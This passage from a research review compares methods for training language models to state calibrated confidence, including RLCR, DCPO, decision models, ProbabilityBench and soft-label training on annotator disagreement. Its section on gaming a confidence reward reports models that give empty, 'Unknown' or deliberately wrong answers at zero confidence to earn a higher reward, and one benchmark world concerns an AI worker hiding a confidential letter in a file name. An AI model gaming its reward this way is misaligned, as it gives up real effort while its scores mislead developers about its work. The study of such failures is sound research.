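RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from RLVR's 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. A model with 63% accuracy would get an ECE of 0.37 by stating complete certainty every time, and the RLVR model did put nearly all its answers above 90%. But it had not been trained to state its confidence. The researchers obtained a figure by adding a sentence to the end of its response, so the comparison partly measures the effect of training a model to state confidence at all. The separate confidence model is a fairer comparison. This second network of the same size, trained to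 predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right, removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA without any change to the reward.

Unlike RLVR, RLCR also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions lowered its ECE only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

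A model rewarded for its stated probabilities, with answers marked by exact match, learns to estimate the chance that its wording matches the key. That can be lower than the chance that a reasonable reader would agree with the answer. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers this way. One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the key is "Lithuanian-born French". With the relevant paragraphs removed, the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. That answer counts as wrong, although many people would accept it.

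The mathematics experiment used 15,000 training problems with numerical answers and averaged the results over three test sets. ECE fell from 0.26 under RLVR to 0.10 under RLCR, while accuracy was nearly unchanged (72.9% and 72.7%). The separate confidence model also had an ECE of 0.10. The RLCR model's written analyses of its uncertainty were often generic and sometimes wrong about the source of the doubt. In a problem about films watched by five friends, the model answered 71 instead of 63 because it failed to subtract the films that the smaller groups had seen together. It attributed its doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the problem and stated 60% confidence. The reward depends on the stated confidence but not on the explanation, so a reader cannot rely on the explanation to distinguish a disputed question from a probable mistake.

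Results on individual datasets were less consistent. CommonsenseQA, which Damani and colleagues included to cover ambiguous questions, is the closest of the six to contested material. After training on HotpotQA, both models answered about 91% of it correctly, but RLCR had an ECE of 0.30 and RLVR only 0.09. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the ECE, so the RLCR model must have been mostly underconfident. Damani and colleagues point out that RLVR did well only because its uniformly high confidence suited an easy dataset. On SimpleQA, where both models were right about 12% of the time, RLCR had an ECE of 0.34 and RLVR 0.88, and RLCR was overconfident. Its confidence had not adjusted enough to the difficulty of unfamiliar questions.

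The gain also varied by model. For the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. After the mathematics training, ECE on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was higher under RLCR (0.12) than under RLVR (0.05). Training on settled questions may therefore do little to calibrate a model's confidence on contested ones, which differ in both subject and source of doubt.

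### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues object that combining the two goals in one reward damages accuracy. In their experiment, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the trained model solved only about 40% of them. They probably calculated confidence from the probability of the generated text, since the overconfidence scores reported with it match those they list for that measure.

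Their explanation is a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. The conflict arises when a model is overconfident overall but its more confident responses are more often right. Making correct responses more likely then also raises average confidence, while reducing the calibration error requires lowering it. Training can lower it by making the confident responses rarer, which reduces accuracy.

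The running item with sampled keys gives an example. Suppose that the model sometimes answers A at 90% and sometimes B at 50%.

| Response | Chance of matching the key | Expected Brier penalty | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 90% | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| B at 50% | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The Brier term alone favors B, because 50% is closer to B's true chance than 90% is to A's. The combined reward still favors A, but by 0.12 instead of the 0.20 under a right-or-wrong reward, so the signal for the better answer is weaker. This conflict fades once the model learns to state a lower probability for A, since A at 60% gets a higher reward than either A at 90% or B at 50%.

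The argument about gradients is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem describes the best final result and the argument describes individual steps toward it. Ma and colleagues' proof also applies only approximately to RLCR, because the proof compares average confidence with average accuracy on a prompt, while RLCR scores each answer separately. How much RLCR reduces accuracy in practice has to be measured, and the two groups report different results.

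| Test | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics, three test sets (Damani and colleagues) | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, five test sets (Ma and colleagues) | 60.4% or 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench v5 (Ma and colleagues) | 32.0% | 26.7% |

Ma and colleagues tested the GRPO model on mathematics both with and without a request to state its confidence. RLCR, which also states its confidence, was 3.9 percentage points less accurate than GRPO without the request. It was only 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO with the request, and more accurate on three of the five test sets. However, the GRPO model had not trained with the request, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered its score. RLCR's largest losses were on the AIME problems. Each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.0% to 32.8%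 on the 2024 set amounts to about two problems.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less on one set and by 1 to 2 points on the other. RLCR therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly on most tasks and perhaps by several points on difficult ones. The studies also set up GRPO differently. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, whereas Ma and colleagues sampled eight and used the standard formula.

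### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The words of the reasoning and answer receive an advantage based only on whether the answer is right, while the words that state the confidence receive one based on how far the stated number is from a target. The target is halfway between the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the accuracy of the group of responses to the prompt. If five of eight answers match the key, the target is 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the signal less noisy.

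On the five mathematics test sets, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, about the same as GRPO and 4.3 points above RLCR. Its ECE of 0.128 was only slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two signals but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This supports their claim that mixing the signals does harm.

But DCPO would handle the 60/40 item worse than RLCR, because its confidence reward uses the absolute gap between the number and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that the keys are sampled and the model has learned always to answer A. The group's accuracy is then 1 when the key is A and 0 when it is B, and so is the target. The expected penalty is

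0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q

which is smallest at q = 1. The best report is 100%, even though the key varies exactly as the annotators do. Group accuracy averages over the model's answers, not over the keys, so it adds no information about the annotators once the answers agree. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training gives accurate confidence assumes a proper scoring rule and does not cover the reward they used. Squaring the gap would bring the best report back to 60%, and the two sets of words could still have separate rewards.

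### Gaming a confidence reward

A model games a confidence reward when it gets a higher reward for bad answers with low confidence than for its best attempts. The simplest case is a reward for calibration alone. When Damani and colleagues continued training their RLVR model with only the Brier term, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

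Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent this. Tan and colleagues describe any such scheme by two curves, which give the rewards for right and wrong answers at each confidence level, and work out which pairs of curves encourage both honesty and effort. If the rewards already make honesty best, the only other requirement is that a right answer near zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR barely meets this requirement, since both earn 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier term reduces the reward for a right answer at zero confidence to −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. An honest attempt then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below one half.

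Damani and colleagues had already seen such gaming in their task with five random options. They let the model give an invalid option if it was very unsure. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid option with zero confidence. However, the same reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. Tan and colleagues then found gaming on realistic questions. The figures below are their model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random from each question.

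| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double Brier weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right-or-wrong plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the double Brier weight, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This pattern would be expected if the model stopped trying to answer the questions it was least likely to get right, and some of its responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. Both of the gameable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did little harm on the original HotpotQA. A model can therefore fail to learn gaming during training even when gaming would earn it a higher reward.

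Rewarding deliberately wrong answers is especially likely on contested items if the keys are sampled, because no answer has a high chance of matching the key. On the 60/40 item, answering A honestly is worth −0.07 with the logarithmic score, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. With the double Brier weight, answering A honestly is still worth 0.12, but if people split 40/30/30 over three answers, the best honest answer is worth −0.08 and a deliberately wrong one is again better. A developer who switched from majority keys to sampled keys under such a reward could find that the model stopped trying to answer the disputed questions.

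Tan and colleagues avoided the problem with the logarithmic score by shrinking its weight to about a fifth. Gaming then raises the reward only when the chance of being right is below about 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the right-or-wrong reward. They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models' errors mostly shifted in the intended direction. None of these rewards would make a model report a dispute that the key leaves out, because each is still highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of matching the key.

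The same analysis connects confidence rewards to the announced thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. Averaging the score over thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t) and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t, the average is RLCR's reward, in which a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q².

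### Models that output probabilities directly

Some recent products return probabilities without writing any text. The company TypeSafe introduced the first of these *decision models*, Jev, in September 2026. A customer supplies a document or record and a set of questions. Each question asks for a choice among options, a position on a scale, or a yes or no, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. Other developers, including OpenAI, Perplexity and Cloudflare, soon released similar models.

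*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) reports that TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the method or the architecture of its model, Jev. The paper also cites an independent comparison in which swapping the words "yes" and "no" between the two descriptions changed about half of Jev's answers. Probabilities that depend so much on labels cannot all be accurate, whatever the training objective.

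An open reimplementation, which may differ from TypeSafe's method, shows how such training could work. The model chooses an option at random according to its own probabilities, and its reward is c − p, where c is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gave it. Antunes and colleagues show that the average update follows the Brier score:

Σ p(c − p) ∇log p = Σ (c − p) ∇p = −½ ∇ Σ (p − c)²

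The sums run over the options, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, this one falls as the model becomes more certain. If the model gives A 90% on the 60/40 item and the keys are sampled, choosing A earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average and choosing B earns 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. Training therefore lowers the probability of A until it reaches 60%, where both choices earn zero on average. So reinforcement learning can preserve the spread of answers as well as the stated probability. With a majority key, choosing A always earns 1 − p, so the model still moves towards 100%.

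Antunes and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the correct option is known, because supervised training on a proper scoring rule has the same optimum without the noise from random choices. Reinforcement learning is useful mainly when the data shows only whether the chosen option was right.

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the supervised approach to confidence that a model states in words. After the model answers, they take the probability it gives to each percentage from 0 to 100, calculate the squared error for each percentage, and train the model to reduce the average error, weighted by those probabilities. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the percentage nearest to its true chance of being right. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.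 The training compares answers with one key, so a majority key would leave disagreement out of ConfTuner's training signal, as it does with RLCR.

### Checking against known probabilities

Real datasets seldom reveal the true probability of an outcome, because each case happens only once. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three simulated worlds. Models read short memos and estimate whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, whether an AI worker has hidden a confidential letter in a file name, or whether a company will default on its debts. Each memo leaves out some facts that determine the outcome. Because the researchers wrote the rules of each world and know how often each omitted fact occurs, they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo.

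The world of paper reviews resembles a sampled key. Its hidden facts include a random adjustment to each paper's score, which represents differences between reviewing committees. Two papers with identical memos can therefore have different outcomes, so an accurate model should report how often such papers succeed.

Dai and colleagues compared eight decision models with eight ordinary language models. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes, but no true probabilities. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the true and reported probabilities. For example, reporting 86% when the true probability is 60% gives a divergence of about 0.20, and reporting 92% gives about 0.39.

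Ordinary language models gave the most accurate probabilities in all three worlds, with GPT-5.6 Terra best for paper reviews and Claude Sonnet 5.5 best for the other two. The decision models' main advantage was price. Perplexity's decision model was the cheapest in every world, and decision models made up ten of the fourteen cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training for calibration, because the models also differ in size, architecture and how much reasoning they do.

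Adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably help. For paper reviews, Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while the divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. For company defaults, both models improved. Each example gives one outcome, just as each item with a sampled key gives one person's answer. A few dozen such outcomes in a prompt can evidently mislead a model about the underlying probability. Training on thousands of sampled keys would average out much more of that noise.

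The uncertainty in these worlds comes from facts the memo leaves out. When 40% of annotators consider a comment toxic, the disagreement may not come from missing facts, since all the annotators read the same words. So good results on ProbabilityBench would not show that a model can estimate the 40%.

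## Can models be trained on the spread of human answers?

Rewarding honest probabilities trains a model to report its uncertainty about the key, but if the key is always the majority answer and the model can predict it, there is no uncertainty to report, even when people disagree. Developers can instead include the disagreement in the training target. A *soft label* gives each answer a probability instead of naming one answer. For the 60/40 item, it assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Researchers have tested this mainly on classifiers, which output probabilities for a fixed list of labels, and more recently on language models trained by reinforcement learning.

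### Soft labels in supervised training

Singh and colleagues trained small networks on ChaosNLI, POPQUORN (texts rated for politeness on five levels) and a selection of CIFAR-10H photographs, on which annotators ranged from near agreement to heavy dispute. For each dataset, they trained separately with the majority key and with soft labels. Each network took its input from a larger pretrained model whose parameters stayed fixed. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

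| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority key | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority key | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on soft labels brought the networks' predictions closer to the spread of annotators' answers on all three datasets. Accuracy against the majority answer rose on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the other two. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that figure matches the reduction for the photographs alone. The reductions in the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%.

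Singh and colleagues also tested whether the networks were least certain about the items that divided people most, by correlating the entropy of the model's probabilities with the entropy of the votes across items. Soft labels raised this *entropy correlation* from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. The ChaosNLI figure is still low, probably because the fixed pretrained model limited what the small network could learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) fine-tuned a whole network on ChaosNLI and reached 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the majority key.

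New annotations can improve accuracy partly by correcting errors in the answer key, independently of any effect from soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects in image classification. Soft labels raised accuracy, and the benefit appeared to be larger for more ambiguous datasets.

A cheaper option is to soften the labels without asking more people. *Label smoothing* takes a fixed part of the target from the keyed answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. With three answers and a setting of 0.3, every keyed answer gets 0.8 and each of the others gets 0.1, whether or not anyone disputed the item. Kohli tried five settings on ChaosNLI. Smoothing reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, compared with 0.136 for soft labels, but it did not improve the entropy correlation. The heaviest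 smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed third of the items (0.143 against 0.167) and did far worse on the least disputed third (0.265 against 0.121). Smoothing lowers confidence in general, but a network needs real votes to learn which items people disagree on.

### Where soft labels did not win

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026, in *Computational Linguistics*) made the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets that covered hate speech, offensive language, misogyny, inference, moral sentiment and law. Two simple methods, soft labels and *repeated labelling*, did best overall. Repeated labelling turns each annotator's answer into a separate training example. Each of the two methods beat training on the majority key in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure.

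Of the ten combinations in which soft labels failed to beat the majority key, eight concern agreement with the majority answer, which is what the majority key trains for. The other two concern the full split of answers, and both came from LLaMA 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a small collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. LLaMA 3 accounts for eight of the ten failures. Kurniawan and colleagues tuned the training settings of the smaller models but used default settings for LLaMA 3, so its failures may reflect poor settings more than model size. On the moral sentiment dataset, which has only about three annotations per item, other methods beat both soft labels and repeated labelling in seven of twelve combinations.

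LLaMA 3 did better with repeated labelling than with soft labels when trained on ChaosNLI. This is surprising because the average loss over an item's separate annotations equals the loss against its soft label, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. Repeated labelling makes ChaosNLI a hundred times larger, but training on soft labels for the same number of steps did not close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that large models benefit from training on one answer at a time.

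The legal dataset contains descriptions of legal problems from people seeking help, and practising lawyers had marked which of 33 areas of law applied. Eighteen lawyers then compared the outputs of pairs of methods. For LLaMA 3, their choices put soft labels first of 13 methods, the majority key fourth and repeated labelling eighth. For RoBERTa, a smaller model, soft labels came fifth and the majority key eighth. The lawyers' preferences support soft labels, though less decisively than the automatic measures do.

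Some of those measures are also too lenient, including the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which many papers report. To calculate it, researchers average the human and model distributions, find the KL divergence of each from that average, and take the mean of the two. If people split 50/50 and a model predicts 20/80, a score based on this divergence is above 0.9 out of 1. Soft accuracy, Kurniawan and colleagues' name for one minus the total variation distance, gives 0.7.

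### Rewarding the annotators' split

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. A language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reads an item and writes a probability for each possible label. GRPO then trains it on this reward:

reward = H(p) × [1 − D(q, p)]

Here p is the annotator distribution and q is the probabilities the model writes. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. H(p) is the entropy of the votes divided by its largest possible value, so it is 0 for a unanimous item and 1 for an even split. Wu and colleagues also trained a version without H(p).

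For comparison, they trained the same model on majority keys, with a reward equal to the probability it stated for the majority answer. On the 60/40 item, the two rewards are highest at different stated probabilities.

| Stated probability of A | Majority reward | Distribution reward, without H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.51 |

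On ChaosNLI, the trained models behaved as expected from these numbers. In the results below, accuracy is how often a model agrees with the majority answer, and distance is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answer distribution and the annotators'.

| Training | ChaosNLI, accuracy | ChaosNLI, distance | MSP-Podcast, accuracy | MSP-Podcast, distance | GoEmotions, accuracy | GoEmotions, distance |
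|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.375 | 0.421 | 0.640 | 0.361 | 0.681 |
| Majority reward | 0.699 | 0.477 | 0.488 | 0.580 | 0.595 | 0.542 |
| Distribution reward without H(p) | 0.736 | 0.192 | 0.482 | 0.550 | 0.611 | 0.449 |
| Distribution reward with H(p) | 0.768 | 0.181 | 0.496 | 0.544 | 0.600 | 0.465 |

On ChaosNLI, the majority reward made the model better at picking the most popular answer but worse at estimating how people split, mainly on the most disputed items. On those items, it scored 0.693 on a measure of overlap where 1 means identical distributions, compared with 0.844 for the untrained model. On items with little disagreement, it scored 0.970. The distribution reward improved accuracy and reduced the distance between the model's predicted distribution and the human one. These results are the most direct experimental support for the claim that rewarding a model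 for matching a majority key teaches it to overstate agreement.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer key, because the form of the reward changed too. The majority reward is linear in the stated probability, so it is not a proper scoring rule. A model that gives A a 70% chance of being the majority answer still maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%. Some of the damage may therefore come from the linear reward, and a Brier score against the same majority key would have shown how much. The majority reward also differs from the usual right-or-wrong reward, which ignores stated probabilities.

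It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning adds anything to ordinary soft-label training. Wu and colleagues compare their model with quoted results from an older supervised method, not with the same model trained by supervision on soft labels. The older method came closer to the annotators than their model did on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI (0.181 against 0.191), but not on the MNLI part (0.197 against 0.173). Kohli's supervised network, with only 86 million parameters, matched the majority on 77.8% of its ChaosNLI test items. The test items and starting models differ, so the methods cannot be ranked from these figures, but nothing in them suggests that the reward was essential.

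### Weaker gains on emotions

The other two datasets concern emotions. MSP-Podcast contains clips of podcast speech labeled with eight possible emotions, and GoEmotions contains Reddit comments, which Wu and colleagues sorted into six emotions and a neutral category. On both, the majority reward moved the model closer to the annotators instead of further away. The untrained model was so far from the annotators that learning the usual label for each kind of item improved its probabilities as well as its top answer.

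The distribution reward still came closer to the annotators than the majority reward did, but only slightly on MSP-Podcast, where the distances were 0.544 and 0.580. On GoEmotions they were 0.465 and 0.542, with almost equal accuracy. Both datasets typically have 5 to 12 votes per item, far fewer than ChaosNLI, and so few votes limit how small the distance can get. A model that reported exactly 60/40 for the running item would still be about 0.16 away, on average, from the split in a new panel of five. The distances on the emotion datasets are much larger than that, so noisy votes explain only part of them.

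### Does the extra weight for disputed items do anything?

Wu and colleagues included the weight H(p) so that disputed items would have more influence on training. On ChaosNLI, the version with the weight had higher accuracy (0.768 against 0.736) and macro-F1 (0.758 against 0.686), which combines precision and recall and counts rare labels as much as common ones. But the paper's GRPO formula should cancel the weight almost completely.

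H(p) depends only on the annotators' votes, so it is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose four responses have distribution rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The best response is 0.15 above the average and the standard deviation is about 0.112, so its advantage is about +1.34. Multiplying the rewards by an H(p) of 0.5 halves both figures, so the advantage is still about +1.34. The only other term in the calculation is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001, which would change the advantage in this example only in the third decimal place.

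The weight does have an effect when annotators are unanimous. H(p) is then zero, so every response gets zero reward and the item no longer contributes to training. This applies to about 23% of MSP-Podcast and 22% of GoEmotions. On GoEmotions, the version with the weight matched the annotators slightly less closely, possibly because the model no longer learned from unanimous items. Such items can explain little on ChaosNLI, where the reported gain was largest, because only 12% of its items had low disagreement of any kind, and complete agreement among 100 people is rarer still.

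The paper's appendix gives no other explanation, but it does state that each result comes from a single training run. Across Singh and colleagues' ten runs on ChaosNLI with a different model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points. A difference of 3.2 points between two single runs could therefore be largely chance. The program may also have differed from the published formula. If it scaled rewards over a whole batch of prompts, for example, the weight would have worked as intended. Until someone repeats the runs, the evidence supports the distribution reward but not the extra weight.

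Li and colleagues describe a related side effect of this scaling in a study of film, book and music recommendations. When the reward for a title is the share of people who named it, a title named by one person out of 40 can earn the same advantage as one named by all 40, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Similarly, if the rewards for a model's four responses to a contested item differ only slightly, GRPO magnifies the differences, including those caused by noise in the votes.

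### Matching the split over repeated answers

A model can also reproduce the annotators' split by varying its answer across responses, without stating any probabilities. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners*, using a model that describes how a voice sounds in conversation. About ten listeners judged the emotion, arousal, warmth and confidence of each recording. The model gives one label for each quality in each response, so any spread appears only across responses.

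The distribution rewards compare the listeners' share for a label with that label's frequency among the model's other responses to the same recording. In one version, the reward is the listeners' share divided by the model's frequency, capped at 5. If listeners split 60/40 between A and B, and the model answers A in 14 of 16 responses and B in two, then after a small correction for rare labels, each A gets 0.6/0.82, or about 0.73, and each B gets 0.4/0.12, or about 3.4. This makes B more likely, and the effect weakens as the model's mix approaches the listeners' split. This version is based on the KL divergence used in soft-label training. The others are based on the total variation distance and the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the model and the listeners.

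| Reward | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| Match with one random listener | 74.4% | 48.4% |
| Match with the majority | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| Share of listeners who chose the label | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Total variation distance | 67.3% | 49.7% |
| KL divergence | 69.6% | 50.1% |
| Reverse KL divergence | 68.6% | 44.7% |

Although a vote-share reward uses all the votes, it does not preserve the split between them, because the model gets the most reward by always giving the most popular label. Training with this reward gave the highest accuracy against the majority vote. Training with the KL reward gave the highest macro-F1, which is consistent with the model giving rare labels more often, but accuracy was about eight points lower.

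Wu and colleagues found no such loss on ChaosNLI, and the form of the output probably explains the difference. If A is the majority answer, a model that states 60% for A and 40% for B still matches the majority with its top answer, while a model that answers A 60% of the time matches it only 60% of the time. Jiang and colleagues scored the rewards only by agreement with the majority vote, so their comparison does not show how closely any of the models matched the listeners' split.

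The poor result for reverse KL is harder to explain. Like ordinary KL, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so Singh and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it is lowest when the model puts everything on the most popular answer. When the model cannot match the split exactly, reverse KL penalises missing a rare label less than ordinary KL does, which would lower macro-F1.

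### Learning from one annotation per item

The Jensen–Shannon reward requires several annotations per item. If each item has only one random annotator's answer, the target might be 100% A for 60% of similar items and 100% B for the rest. Without the weight, reporting 60% for A then earns about 0.46 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.60. The model would learn to be certain, as it does under a majority key.

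The Brier and logarithmic scores avoid this. If 60% of annotators choose an answer, a model's average score over random annotators is still best when it gives that answer a probability of 60%. Training on one random annotation for each of many similar items can therefore teach a model the split, if it does not memorise the labels.

Single annotations make the reward noisier. In Li and colleagues' film recommendation data, the choice of which person's reply to score against accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. They prove that averaging over the people who answered removes this noise and leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as the scale of the rewards stays fixed. Averaging also helped in the voice experiment, where rewarding the model with the vote share gave accuracy 3.4 points higher than rewarding it for matching one random listener, though the expected reward is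 the same.

### How many annotators are enough?

Kohli measured how the benefit of soft labels grows with the number of annotators. Kohli drew panels of 3 to 100 votes from the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item, trained the 86-million-parameter network on the panels' vote shares, and tested it against all 100 votes on new items. The percentages below give each panel size's improvement over the majority key as a share of the improvement from 100-person soft labels.

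| Annotators per item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority key | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

About ten annotators are enough to bring the model's probabilities close to the annotators' shares overall, but learning which items divide people takes 20 to 50. Kohli's explanation is that the KL divergence between the probabilities and the shares depends mostly on the most popular answer's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy, the measure of how divided people are, also depends on the smaller shares. A panel of three would be unanimous on the 60/40 item 28% of the time, making it look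 settled, while a panel of ten would be unanimous less than 1% of the time.

Adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers further reduces the number of annotators needed. It prevents an answer from getting a probability of zero when nobody on a small panel chooses it. With this correction, ten annotators produced a KL divergence of 0.137, almost the same as 100 annotators without it. The entropy correlation improved less, to 0.617.

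The pattern held for a second, larger network and for DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. On DICES-990, training with labels from three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds may not carry over to tasks with more labels or to large language models, which Kohli did not test. Kohli also used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide which version of each network to keep, so a project with only ten annotators throughout might do slightly worse.

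The study fixed the number of items, so it does not show whether a limited budget is better spent on more items or on more answers per item. A developer who can pay for 10,000 answers might learn more from one answer each on 10,000 items than from ten each on 1,000. Either choice is consistent with the theory of proper scoring rules.

### Probabilities, prose and new subjects

Most of these models cannot hedge in words. The networks trained by Singh and colleagues and by Kohli produce only label probabilities. Kurniawan and colleagues replaced the part of LLaMA 3 that generates text with one that scores labels. Wu and colleagues kept a model that can write, but their training prompts instructed it to list probabilities without any explanation.

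The researchers give one example as evidence that the training also changed the model's reasoning. The first text says that economists tired of clever analyses and turned to collecting data, and the second says that people tired of both. The annotators' answers were 45% entailment, 17% neutral and 38% contradiction. The untrained model gave contradiction 100% and denied that any other reading was valid. The trained model described two readings and gave 20% to entailment, 50% to neutral and 30% to contradiction. This is closer to the annotators' answers overall, but it puts half the probability on the one they chose least.

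The prompt for this example also asked whether there were several valid interpretations and told the model to describe them, so the example does not show that the model would mention a dispute when a user simply asked a question. Wu and colleagues say they did not test open-ended writing or longer conversations. The voice model writes descriptions alongside its labels, but its reward depended only on the labels.

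Evidence of transfer is similarly narrow. Kohli trained networks on the votes of 80 annotators and tested them on new items against the votes of the other 20. Soft labels still did better than the majority key, with an entropy correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.43. What the networks learned therefore applied to other people from the same pool. The emotion and safety experiments each trained and tested a model on the same kind of material. None of these studies trained a model on disputes in one subject and tested whether it recognised disputes in another.

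## Can models be rewarded for naming every acceptable answer?

Training on the annotators' split requires a count of how many people chose each answer. An *acceptable-answer set* requires less information because it only lists all the answers that count as correct for an item. For the 60/40 item, the set contains A and B. If five annotators are chosen at random, there is a 91% chance that each answer gets at least one vote, so a small panel usually finds the whole set. Someone still has to decide how much support makes an answer acceptable. If a single vote is enough, the set will also include careless answers.

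### Accepting any answer or rewarding the full list

Developers can use a set of acceptable answers in two ways. The simpler way is to give a reward of 1 for any single answer in the set. On the 60/40 item, A and B both earn 1, so the expected reward is the same however often the model chooses each. In a GRPO group of five A's and three B's, every advantage is zero. Training no longer penalizes the minority answer, but it also doesn't correct a model that already answers A 99.9% of the time.

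The model can even stop giving B, an acceptable answer, while it learns to avoid a wrong one. Suppose it answers A, also acceptable, 60% of the time, B 20% and an unacceptable answer, C, 20%. If acceptable answers earn a reward of 1 and unacceptable ones 0, its average reward is 0.8. In a plain gradient step, each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average, which gives +0.12 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.16 for C. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although both earn the same reward.

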